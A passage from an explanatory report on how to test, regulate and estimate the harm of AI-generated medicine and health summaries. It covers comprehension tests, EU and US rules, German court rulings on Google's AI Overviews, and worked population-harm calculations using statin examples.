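The guidance gives three possible measures, which produce very different results here:

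> Correct decisions among everyone = (342 + 10) / 400 = 88%
>
> Correct decisions among those who would take it = 342 / 372 = 92%
>
> Correct decisions among those who should not take it = 10 / 40 = 25%

The first two figures look reassuring even though three quarters of the people at risk would take the drug. The company must choose its main measure in advance and should discuss it with the FDA. The third measure is the most useful for an AI summary that omits a condition, because the error endangers only the people to whom the condition applies.

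A company can also define in advance when a technically wrong decision is acceptable. For example, a 54-year-old who knows that a drug is for people aged 55 and over might still choose it and explain that they turn 55 in a month. This avoids counting a harmless choice as a failure, but an interviewer has to ask for the reason. As with label comprehension, a correct decision in the study does not guarantee correct use at home.

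### Patient documents with lighter requirements

Regulators do not test all patient information this thoroughly. US pharmacies must give patients a Medication Guide with certain prescription drugs that carry serious risks. PolicyRisk's *Drug Warning Labels* reports an FDA estimate that pharmacies hand out about 506 million guides a year and spend about three minutes on each. The regulations require understandable, non-technical language but do not set a pass mark for reader comprehension.

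In 2023 the FDA proposed replacing these guides with Patient Medication Information, a standard one-page document for prescription drugs that people take at home. In September 2025 the Federal Register's *Unified Agenda* (2025) still listed the proposal as a long-term FDA action. In August 2026 the US health department moved it to the final rule stage, according to RAPS (2026), a professional body for regulatory specialists. This brings the rule closer to completion but does not put it into force.

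The EU's Clinical Trials Regulation sets separate requirements for research results. The organisation responsible for a drug trial must provide a summary for lay people, normally within a year of the trial's end. The summary must cover ten items, including who took part, the side effects and the overall results. The regulation does not require testing the summary on readers, so one that covers all ten items could still confuse most of the public.

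A similar list of required contents would still help auditors find omissions in AI summaries.

### A comprehension test for an AI summary

Suppose a search engine summarises the leaflet for a packet of 200 mg ibuprofen tablets. The leaflet tells people who have had a stomach ulcer not to take them, but the AI summary leaves this out:

> Adults can take one or two tablets up to three times a day, at least four hours apart. Do not take more than six in 24 hours. Do not take ibuprofen in the last three months of pregnancy. If your stools turn black, stop taking it and get medical help at once.

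Researchers show this summary to 400 people, 100 of whom have low literacy. They take the questions from the leaflet and have pharmacists agree on the answers. They set a target of 90 per cent for the four most dangerous mistakes and 80 per cent for the gap between doses. The number of right answers needed for the 90 per cent target is:

> Share needed = 0.90 + 1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 / 400) = 0.929
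>
> Number needed = 0.929 × 400 = 371.8, or 372 people

The same calculation for the 80 per cent target gives 336. The targets and results are invented, since the FDA lets the targets vary by medicine.

| Question | Right answer | Needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom took two tablets at 8 am, noon and 4 pm. Can he take two more at 8 pm? | No, he has reached the daily limit | 372 | 381, pass |
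| Ana is eight months pregnant. Can she take it? | No | 372 | 378, pass |
| Raj had a stomach ulcer last year. Can he take it? | No, because of the ulcer | 372 | 168, fail |
| Mia's stools have turned black. What should she do? | Stop taking it and get help at once | 372 | 366, fail |
| Lena took a tablet at 9 am. When can she take another? | 1 pm or later | 336 | 349, pass |

The summary fails because it has to convey every main message. The 168 people who answered correctly about Raj must have known about ulcers already. If the researchers had accepted a plain "no" and the other 232 had guessed, about 116 more would have been right by luck, and the score would have risen to 284. If the researchers had written the questions from the summary instead of the leaflet, they would not have asked about ulcers.

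The score for black stools is 91.5 per cent, which is above the target, but the result fails because the lower end of the confidence interval is 88.4 per cent, which is below it. Suppose that only 82 of the 100 people with low literacy answered correctly, compared with 284 of the other 300. The summary would then need clearer wording even if the overall result had passed, because black stools can be a sign of bleeding in the gut, which can be an emergency.

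The European test would also catch the missing ulcer warning, since a group of 20 people would almost never include 16 who got that question right. But if 91.5 per cent of the public understood the advice about black stools, that question would pass 98 per cent of the time.

To find out whether the summary is better or worse than the leaflet, the researchers would need a second group that reads the leaflet. They should also recruit people who have had ulcers and ask whether they would take the tablets themselves. Neither addition would be difficult, although the researchers would have to stop participants from acting on the faulty summary afterwards.

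### Testing a text that changes

A leaflet stays the same until the company revises it, and the EU guideline calls for further consultation after significant changes. A search engine or chatbot may produce a different summary each time someone asks the same question, so the search engine in the example might never again show the text that the 400 people tested.

Researchers could test a random sample of outputs by choosing real searches about the medicine in proportion to how often people make them. They would save each summary as it appears on a phone and record which parts stay hidden until the reader taps, much as the European Commission requires a full-colour mock-up of the leaflet. Different readers would then see different summaries.

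An average over all readers can hide a few dangerous summaries. Suppose 99 per cent of the summaries are good, and 95 per cent of their readers answer the question about the daily limit correctly. The other 1 per cent give a wrong limit, and only 10 per cent of their readers answer correctly.

> Correct answers = 0.99 × 95% + 0.01 × 10% = 94.2%

That is about 377 of 400 people, which meets the 90 per cent target even though the bad summaries mislead nearly everyone who reads them. The EU rule against combining the results of different questions suggests that researchers should similarly not let good summaries compensate for dangerous ones.

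A two-stage test would avoid this problem. In the first stage, pharmacists or a validated classifier would check a large sample of summaries for a fixed list of messages, such as the daily limit and the ulcer warning. In the second, members of the public would read a smaller sample of those that passed. The first stage needs a large sample because serious errors may be rare. If 300 randomly chosen summaries contain no dangerous error, the true rate could still be as high as 1 per cent. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 summaries with no dangerous error.

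Collecting that many summaries is feasible, since auditors testing AI Overviews sent Google 3,611 questions in three days. Checking them is harder, because a classifier that misses one omission in ten would make the summaries look safer than they are. Readers must also be able to see the summaries that passed. If the search engine writes a new summary for every query, a good result describes the system's usual performance but can't serve as approval of any particular text.

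The European Commission lets drug companies use test results from a similar leaflet instead of testing a new one if they can justify it, for example when two medicines belong to the same class and have the same safety issues. AI developers might likewise test summaries of one painkiller and apply the results to another. This is riskier for AI, because the system could summarize the first medicine correctly and get a number wrong for the second.

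A company can also take a shortcut by testing a leaflet in one language and then checking the translations carefully. That would not be enough for a system that writes a separate answer in each language. DeVerna and colleagues report that AI health answers are substantially less accurate and less consistent in languages other than English.

Developers could also keep the wording fixed where errors would be most dangerous. For example, a search engine could copy dose limits and warnings word for word from the approved leaflet and let the AI explain only the rest. Regulators could test the fixed text once, as they do now. Sampling would have to continue because the AI might still add something misleading around that text or choose the wrong leaflet, but it could focus on those two faults. Each new version of the model would need a new sample, since the old results would apply to a system people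 no longer use.

None of these methods covers long chatbot conversations very well, because the chatbot's answers depend on what the user mentions. Researchers would need to let people consult the chatbot themselves, as in the UK trial by Bean and colleagues.

### Duties in the United States

A drug company has a strong reason to run these tests because it needs a regulator's approval to sell the medicine. Most AI summaries reach the public without such approval. DeVerna and colleagues write that hospitals using AI are subject to existing oversight, including professional licensing and malpractice law, while consumer chatbots are entirely outside that system.

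US law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In 2016 Congress excluded some software that supports medical decisions, but only if it advises health professionals. The FDA revised its guidance on such software in January 2026, but it could not extend the exclusion to software that advises patients because the limit is in the statute. Software that interprets a patient's symptoms can therefore be a medical device, but FDA policy treats general patient education as outside device regulation.

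An AI summary of a medicine leaflet probably counts as patient education, whereas an app sold to tell people whether they are having a heart attack could count as a medical device. General chatbots are harder to classify because people use them for both purposes. The maker's intention affects the classification, so a company has a legal reason as well as a medical one to state that its chatbot does not replace a doctor.

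California's AB 3030, which took effect on 1 January 2025, covers hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices. If they use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters, they must disclose this in the message and explain how to contact a person. They are exempt if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. The law covers an AI-written after-visit summary from a clinic, but not an AI Overview or an answer from ChatGPT. It also requires no test of accuracy or comprehension. Blanchard and colleagues found weak and mixed results for general warnings, which suggests that disclosure alone will prevent few wrong decisions.

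A federal rule on discrimination in health care, in effect since July 2024, comes closer to requiring a check of the text. It applies to health providers that receive federal money, and requires a qualified human translator to review machine translations when accuracy is essential or the original text contains complex technical language. A hospital that uses AI to translate discharge instructions into Spanish would need this review. The rule does not require a human review if the hospital uses AI to rewrite the same instructions in simpler English, although the rewrite could also omit a dose or a warning.

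### Duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act mainly helps people recognise AI-generated material. According to DeVerna and colleagues, developers must add machine-readable marks to what their systems generate, and AI-written text published on matters of public interest must be labelled. The 2024 text required these duties to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market more time to add the marks. A label does not show whether the text is correct, and a reader may already know that an AI Overview comes from AI.

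The Act sets stricter requirements for AI in many medical devices, including risk management and human oversight. Those requirements do not apply to a general search summary just because someone asks about a medicine.

The Digital Services Act is more relevant to Google Search, which the Commission classed as a very large search engine in 2023. Such services must assess and reduce serious risks from their systems, including risks to public health. Google could use a sample of AI summaries as evidence in this assessment, but the law does not specify a comprehension test or a pass mark. It also gives approved researchers a right to data from the largest services. According to DeVerna and colleagues, companies have fallen well short of the EU's access requirements.

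Van Kolfschooten and Gross want more specific rules. In *Invisible prescribers*, they argue that regulators should treat AI search results as digital health communication and hold them to standards of transparency, accuracy and accountability. In one of their examples, Microsoft's Copilot listed symptoms of a heart attack in women but left out cold sweats and sudden shortness of breath, an omission that labelling the answer as AI-generated would not fix.

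### German rulings on AI Overviews

German courts have started to decide who is responsible when an AI answer is false. On 28 May 2026, a Munich regional court granted a preliminary injunction against Google (LG München I, 2026). AI Overviews had wrongly linked two publishers to subscription scams, apparently by mixing them up with other companies. The court banned Google from repeating most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

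Under earlier German case law, a search engine usually had to act only after someone pointed out an obvious legal violation on a page it linked to. The Munich court decided that this protection does not cover AI Overviews because they are Google's own statements. Google combines and weighs material from several pages, and in this case it made a connection that none of them contained. For the same reason, the court refused to apply the Digital Services Act's protection for companies that only store other people's content.

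Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links. LG München I rejected this defence because the Overview read as a complete answer and gave no sign that it might be unreliable. The judges compared it to a newspaper headline, for which a publisher can be liable even if the article inside is more accurate. Their view of readers fits the experiment by Bink and colleagues, in which many people opened none of the search results.

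The ruling may not last. Google told The Decoder that the decision was not yet final (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026), and Tech Times reported on 12 June that the company would appeal (*Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*, 2026).

Four days after the Munich decision, a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over AI search summaries, according to *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Grünecker. The judges thought users would understand that the AI was summarizing other people's websites. The two decisions can coexist because they involved different areas of law, but the courts disagreed about whose statement an AI summary is.

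Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees German courts converging on holding companies responsible, but does not discuss the Berlin decision. Two of the other cases involve medicine:

- In Frankfurt, surgeons objected to an AI Overview about penis-lengthening operations, which they thought would frighten patients away. PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI Overview lawsuit* reports that they lost, although the court accepted that Google could be liable for false information. The legal basis was competition law, according to heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI*.
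- In Hamm, a consumer association sued a company over the chatbot on a medical practice's website, which had falsely described two doctors as specialists. The May 2026 decision was still not final in June, and the court had allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

The plaintiffs in these cases were businesses, doctors and a consumer association, and none was a patient injured by a wrong answer. The Munich publishers relied on a company's right to protect its reputation. A patient who took too many tablets would need a different legal basis and, to win damages, would have to show that the summary caused the injury. The Hamm case is more promising for prevention because a consumer association can act before anyone is hurt.

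In the Munich ruling, LG München I found that Google can compare an Overview with its source pages, at least after someone complains. The publishers had complained twice, and the court found that Google had not made the comparison. The court left open whether the duty to check begins only with a complaint. Patients cannot complain about errors they have not noticed, so a duty that depended on complaints would protect companies' reputations better than patients' health.

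Google would also need to check for omissions, because the ibuprofen summary leaves out the ulcer warning even though every sentence in it matches the leaflet.

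## Estimating harm across a population of readers

To estimate how many people a kind of summary injures, researchers have to combine the steps from error to injury and subtract the injuries that would have happened anyway.

### From readings to injuries

The calculation multiplies the number of readings by the chance of getting through every step, once for the AI summary (marked 1) and once for the baseline (marked 0):

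> Extra injuries = N × (e₁ × t₁ × a₁ × i₁ − e₀ × t₀ × a₀ × i₀)

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | Readings, each of which is one person seeing one answer |
| e | Chance that the answer contains an error that bears on the reader's decision |
| t | Chance that the reader takes in the error and does not find a correction elsewhere |
| a | Chance that a reader who has taken it in makes a harmful choice because of it |
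| i | Chance that the harmful choice injures the reader |

Each chance applies only to readers who completed the previous step, so researchers have to be careful when using numbers from published studies. In the experiment by Bink and colleagues, the wrong Overview lowered correct answers by 22.7 percentage points among everyone assigned to it, including people who ignored it. That figure already combines t and a, so entering it as the value of a and then multiplying by t would adjust for inattentive readers twice.

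Matthews, Herrett and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of statin related media coverage on use of statins*, made the last part of this calculation for the critical press coverage of statins described earlier. British prescribing records indicated that 218,971 more people than expected stopped taking these cholesterol-lowering drugs in the six months after it. This figure replaced the first four terms, so the researchers only had to estimate injuries. They assumed that the people who stopped had a 20 per cent risk of a heart attack, stroke or similar event over ten years, and that statins cut this risk by 19 per cent:

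> 218,971 × 0.20 × 0.19 = 8,321

The researchers estimated 6,372 extra events over ten years, after allowing for people who would have stopped taking statins or died anyway. The estimate fell by about two-thirds, to 2,173, when they assumed that 66 per cent of the people who stopped went back to their statins within a year and lost no protection. They did not count any benefits of stopping.

### "Can I stop taking my statin?"

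Suppose older people who take a statin ask Google whether they can stop. The error to count is an answer that says stopping is safe and they need not ask a doctor. Stopping is sometimes reasonable. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Discontinuing Statins for Primary Prevention in Older Adults* describes a guideline that suggests stopping at the end of life, and adds that some other patients may choose to stop because of personal goals. The term *a* should therefore cover only people for whom stopping is a bad choice.

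| Term | Low | Middle | High | Measured or assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readings in a year (N) | 100,000 | 1 million | 10 million | Assumed |
| Relevant error (e₁) | 1% | 5% | 22% | High value measured on other questions, the rest assumed |
| Taken in (t₁) | 20% | 50% | 80% | Assumed |
| Harmful choice (a₁) | 1% | 5% | 20% | Assumed |
| Injury within a year (i₁) | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.3% | High value measured, middle calculated, low assumed |
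| Injuries before subtracting the baseline | 0.002 | 5 | 4,576 | |

The high value for errors comes from *Does the Citation Matter?* and is probably too high for this purpose because it can include harmless inaccuracies. The high value for harmful choices is close to the effect Bink and colleagues found, but it is much easier to answer a question wrongly in an experiment than to stop taking a medicine.

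The injury term has the best evidence, though that evidence conflicts. In *Statin Discontinuation and Cardiovascular Events Among Older People in Denmark*, Thompson, Morin and colleagues (2021) followed 67,418 long-term statin users aged 75 and over. Among people who already had cardiovascular disease, they found one extra major event a year for every 77 who stopped, which gives the high value of 1.3 per cent. Among people without it, they found one for every 112. The middle value is the ten-year risk from the British study divided by ten.

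The low value reflects a 2026 trial that randomly assigned 1,160 people aged 75 or over to stop or continue their statins. Those who stopped had no more cardiovascular events than those who continued, according to Epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, but a trial of that size could easily miss an increase of 0.4 per cent a year. The true value is probably above zero, because in a trial of nearly 5,000 people over 70, a statin reduced major cardiovascular events by 30 per cent over about six years, according to the American College of Cardiology's *STAREE* (2026). However, that trial tested starting a statin, and stopping one after years of use may have a different effect.

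The low and high totals differ by a factor of more than two million, but they occur only if all the terms are at their lowest or all are at their highest. Changing one term at a time, with the others at their middle values, shows which terms affect the total most.

| Term changed | Injuries with its low value | Injuries with its high value |
|---|---|---|
| Readings | 0.5 | 50 |
| Relevant error | 1 | 22 |
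| Harmful choice | 1 | 20 |
| Injury | 1.3 | 16 |
| Taken in | 2 | 8 |

The number of readings affects the estimate most, partly because researchers outside Google have little data on it and have to allow a wide range. *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook* (Allen, 2025) had better data on exposure and also found that it mattered most. The study combined persuasion experiments with data on 13,206 links and about 233 million American users. In total, posts that encouraged doubts about vaccines but that fact-checkers had not flagged reduced people's intention to get vaccinated 46 times as much as flagged misinformation did. The flagged posts were more persuasive per view, but far fewer people saw them. One newspaper article about a doctor who died after a vaccination got more than six times as many views as all the flagged posts together, according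 to CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota.

Whether a summary does more harm than good depends on the baseline and on every term in the formula except the number of readings, which multiplies both halves equally.

### When a summary prevents injuries

With the middle values, 5 per cent of summaries are wrong, and they injure five people per million readings. Suppose that 3 per cent of the pages people would otherwise have read contain the same error, and that the other terms do not change. Those pages would have injured three people, so the summaries cause two extra injuries. If 8 per cent of the pages contained the error, they would have injured eight people, so the summaries would prevent three injuries (a result of −3).

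Many patients come across discouraging information about statins elsewhere. *The Statin Paradox*, a 2026 review, cites a survey of 180 patients in which 37 per cent had heard something negative about the drugs, nearly always from the media. Some of that information may have been correct.

If readers would otherwise have had no advice, there is no other text whose errors can be compared with the summary's, so the estimate has to be based on readers' decisions. Suppose that 1 per cent of a million readers would unwisely stop taking their statin if they read nothing. Suppose also that a correct summary halves that share among those who take it in, while a faulty one adds five percentage points.

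| Readers | Number | Would stop without advice | Stop with the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take in a correct summary | 475,000 | 4,750 | 2,375 |
| Take in a faulty summary | 25,000 | 250 | 1,500 |
| Take in neither | 500,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 8,875 |

The faulty summaries lead 1,250 more people to stop taking their statins, and five of them are injured as a result. The correct summaries keep 2,375 people on their statins and prevent between nine and ten injuries, so overall the faulty and correct summaries together prevent four or five injuries. Advice with errors also beat no advice in the NOHARM benchmark by Wu and colleagues.

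### Why average values give the wrong total

The formula treats every reader as average, which makes it inaccurate if the same people are more likely to go through several of the steps toward harm. For example, people with low health literacy may miss the correction to an error and also suffer more from the resulting choice, perhaps because they wait longer to seek help.

Suppose that half the readers of the statin summaries have low health literacy. They take in the error uncorrected 80 per cent of the time, and a harmful choice injures 0.6 per cent of them. For the other half, the figures are 20 per cent and 0.2 per cent. The averages are still 50 per cent and 0.4 per cent, as in the middle column, but the product is larger:

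> Product of the averages = 50% × 0.4% = 0.20%
>
> Average of the products = (80% × 0.6% + 20% × 0.2%) / 2 = 0.26%

The estimate rises from 5 injuries to 6.5, and about nine in ten of those injuries happen to people with low health literacy. An estimate based on averages would not show the increase or how heavily the injuries fall on this group.

Age could have a similar effect. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) found that Overviews reduced clicks to other websites more among people over 37 than among younger people, so older readers may be less likely to find a correction. Matthews and colleagues found that press coverage increased stopping more among older patients, who also tend to lose more by stopping.

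One term can also be higher where another is lower. Someone who has just had a heart attack faces more danger from stopping treatment, but is probably more reluctant to stop. The remedy in either case is to calculate harm separately for each group and add up the results, which requires data on how each group reads and acts.

### Hiding summaries from some users

Agarwal and Sen have already built a tool that could supply some of these data. They recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer, and had them install an extension for two weeks in early 2026. For 374 people, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Another 396 saw Google as usual, and the rest were sent to Google's conversational AI Mode.

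| Searches that triggered an Overview | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to other websites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |

On searches that did not trigger an Overview, the two groups behaved alike, which is good evidence that the Overviews caused the difference. More than 95 per cent of people in both groups noticed no change or were unsure. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that people clicked on a result in 8 per cent of visits with an Overview and 15 per cent of visits without one, but it did not assign people at random, so some of that gap could come from differences between the questions.

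Researchers could hide Overviews only on health searches and later ask participants what they did. This is easier to justify than planting an error, since participants whose Overviews are hidden see ordinary results. To learn which participants saw a faulty summary, researchers would also need to save the text of the Overviews. *SearchLog* (2026) describes an extension that does this in laboratory studies.

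The design's main weakness is its small sample. The two main groups made 29,423 searches that triggered an Overview. Even if every one of those searches had been about stopping a statin and had shown a summary, the expected number of injuries would be 0.15, using the middle values. The extension also missed searches on phones, where a worried person may be more likely to look something up. People willing to install tracking software may also not be typical.

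A company that runs its own search engine can recruit far more people. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analyses an experiment in which The Washington Post showed AI answers to 10,922 of 37,561 readers who searched its website. Google could run a similar experiment on millions of health searches, but it would not see most health outcomes. Outside researchers would also depend on a company with a commercial interest in the result.

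### Comparing places and searches over time

Google introduced AI Overviews in different places at different times, so researchers can compare places without anyone's cooperation. Overviews became standard in the United States in May 2024 but reached the European Union only in early 2025. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, used this delay to compare search visits to about half a million English Wikipedia articles with visits to the same articles in German and French. English visits fell by 5.45 per cent relative to German ones and 4.82 per cent relative to French ones.

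This method, known as difference-in-differences, assumes that visits in each language would have changed at the same rate without Overviews. The study also had to use language as a proxy for country, but only about 40 per cent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. Many of the readers counted as exposed had therefore never seen an Overview, so the study probably underestimated the effect.

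Researchers could compare hospital admissions or prescriptions in the same way, but they could not distinguish a small effect from ordinary illness. In the Danish study, people without cardiovascular disease who kept taking statins had 24 major events a year per 1,000 people, or 24,000 per million. Five extra injuries would raise that by 0.02 per cent, and a bad flu season or a new guideline could change it far more.

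According to *The Rise of AI Search* (2026), in the seven countries that had AI answers in 2024, Google gave them to 51 per cent of health questions but only 1 per cent of questions about Covid. Comparing harm between topics instead of countries is difficult because Google may have given fewer AI answers about Covid if it considered the topic risky, and Covid illness was changing for unrelated reasons. Comparisons between countries are also getting harder, since AI answers had spread to 222 more countries by 2025.

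Researchers could also estimate harm by studying what happens after summaries are withdrawn. After Google removed its Overviews for two searches about liver tests in January 2026, for example, they could have checked whether more people with abnormal results attended follow-up appointments. But similar searches still produced summaries, and the news coverage that led to the removal may also have prompted people to see their doctors.

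Matthews and colleagues used two checks that would help with such a study. They repeated their analysis with glaucoma drugs, which the press coverage should not have affected, and again as if the coverage had begun a year earlier. Neither analysis showed a change. These checks make a general shift in prescribing unlikely, but they cannot rule out another event that affected only statins.

### Linking chats to health records

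*The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls for long-term studies that follow people's use of AI and their health together. Volunteers could share their chatbot conversations and let researchers link these to their prescriptions, appointments and hospital admissions. Clinicians would judge the advice without knowing what happened to the volunteers afterwards. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) uses real conversations from four countries and scores the likelihood and severity of harm separately, each from 1 to 7. These scores are judgements of potential harm, which researchers could test against linked records.

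The biggest weakness is that illness can prompt a person's question and also cause their injury. *Target trial emulation of statin discontinuation in multimorbid older adults with polypharmacy* shows how misleading this can be. The researchers used records to imitate a randomised trial in older people with several illnesses, and adjusted for many differences between those who stopped statins and those who continued.

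| Estimated share within 12 months | Stopped | Continued |
|---|---|---|
| Died of a non-cardiovascular cause | 20% | 11% |
| Had a cardiovascular event, fatal or not | 7% | 8% |

The extra deaths among people who stopped statins are more likely explained by dying patients giving up the drugs than by harm from stopping them. If stopping had caused the deaths, we would expect to see more heart attacks and strokes. People who ask a chatbot whether they can stop may also be sicker than people who never ask, in which case they would have worse outcomes even if the advice were perfect.

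It would be better to compare people who asked nearly the same question and got different answers. Chatbots' replies vary partly by chance, so some users receive good advice and others bad advice for reasons unrelated to their health. But the replies also depend on what users type, and sicker people may describe more symptoms. People who agree to share intimate conversations may also differ from those who refuse, and medical records do not include injuries that nobody treated.

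### The number of patients needed

A recent trial in Kenya shows how many people it takes to study patient outcomes, although its AI advised clinicians, not the public. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without advice from GPT-4o. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. Treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, unexpectedly needed more advanced care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

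Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2 per cent) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0 per cent). But after adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with AI (95 per cent confidence interval from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher). The adjustment mattered because the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics, one of which had 329 patients with AI and only 24 without. The trial therefore does not establish whether the AI helped, did nothing or did slight harm.

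Agweyu and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a fall from 2 to 1 per cent. Suppose instead that AI really did raise failures from 2.0 to 2.2 per cent. The formula used earlier for planted errors gives the number of patients needed in each group:

> n = 7.84 × (0.020 × 0.980 + 0.022 × 0.978) / 0.002² = about 80,600

That assumes each patient's outcome is unrelated to the others. Patients who see the same clinician tend to have similar results, so the researchers multiplied their numbers by 1.5. Doing the same here gives about 121,000 per group, or 25 times as many patients as the trial enrolled. Simulations after the trial also suggested that detecting modest differences in rare events would take more than 100,000 patients, and the researchers decided not to extend the trial.

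A trial of AI summaries would usually need even more people, because most readers would see no error. The next table applies the formula to the statin example, using the middle values. It assumes that nobody who sees ordinary results is misled. It also assumes that 8 per cent of patients do not renew a prescription, which is about the rate in the British records for people without cardiovascular disease.

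| Groups compared | Outcome | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Summary shown or hidden | Cardiovascular event within a year | 15 billion |
| Summary shown or hidden | Statin not renewed | 744,000 |
| Faulty or correct summary | Statin not renewed | 2,100 |

The first study is impossible because it would need more people than are alive. The last is feasible, but if only one summary in 20 is faulty, researchers would have to collect and check about 42,000 summaries to find 2,100 people who had read a faulty one. Which readers saw faulty summaries would also have to be random, and not depend on their questions or health.

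### Delayed appointments and other nearer outcomes

Researchers can make studies manageable by measuring outcomes that happen sooner and more often than injury, such as delayed appointments, skipped tests or unrenewed prescriptions. However, a change in these outcomes may not lead to a change in health.

In the trial of stopping statins, people who stopped had a substantial rise in cholesterol but no more cardiovascular events than those who continued. Someone measuring only cholesterol would have expected harm that the trial did not find. In a trial in Kenya, clinicians with AI had 71 per cent higher odds of writing an appropriate treatment plan, but the trial could not show that fewer treatments failed. Better plans may still help patients by an amount too small for that trial to detect.

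Delayed appointments are harder to interpret than either of these because many of them, like many of the skipped visits in surveys, are harmless. Counting all delays together would make the dangerous ones hard to detect, and would count a summary as harmful even when it correctly told people to stay at home.

The Kenyan trial offers a partial solution. Research assistants phoned patients after 3 and 14 days, and a panel of family doctors reviewed possible failures without knowing which patients' clinicians had used AI. Researchers studying AI summaries could phone people two weeks after a health search and have doctors decide, without seeing the summary, whether any delay was too long for the symptoms. This would exclude most harmless delays, but clinicians would again disagree, as they do when rating potential harm.

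Researchers would still have to estimate how many injuries result when people stop their statins. With the middle values, a million readings lead 1,250 people to stop. Even if a study measured that number exactly, the estimated harm would range from about 1 to 16 cardiovascular events a year, because the risk from stopping is uncertain.
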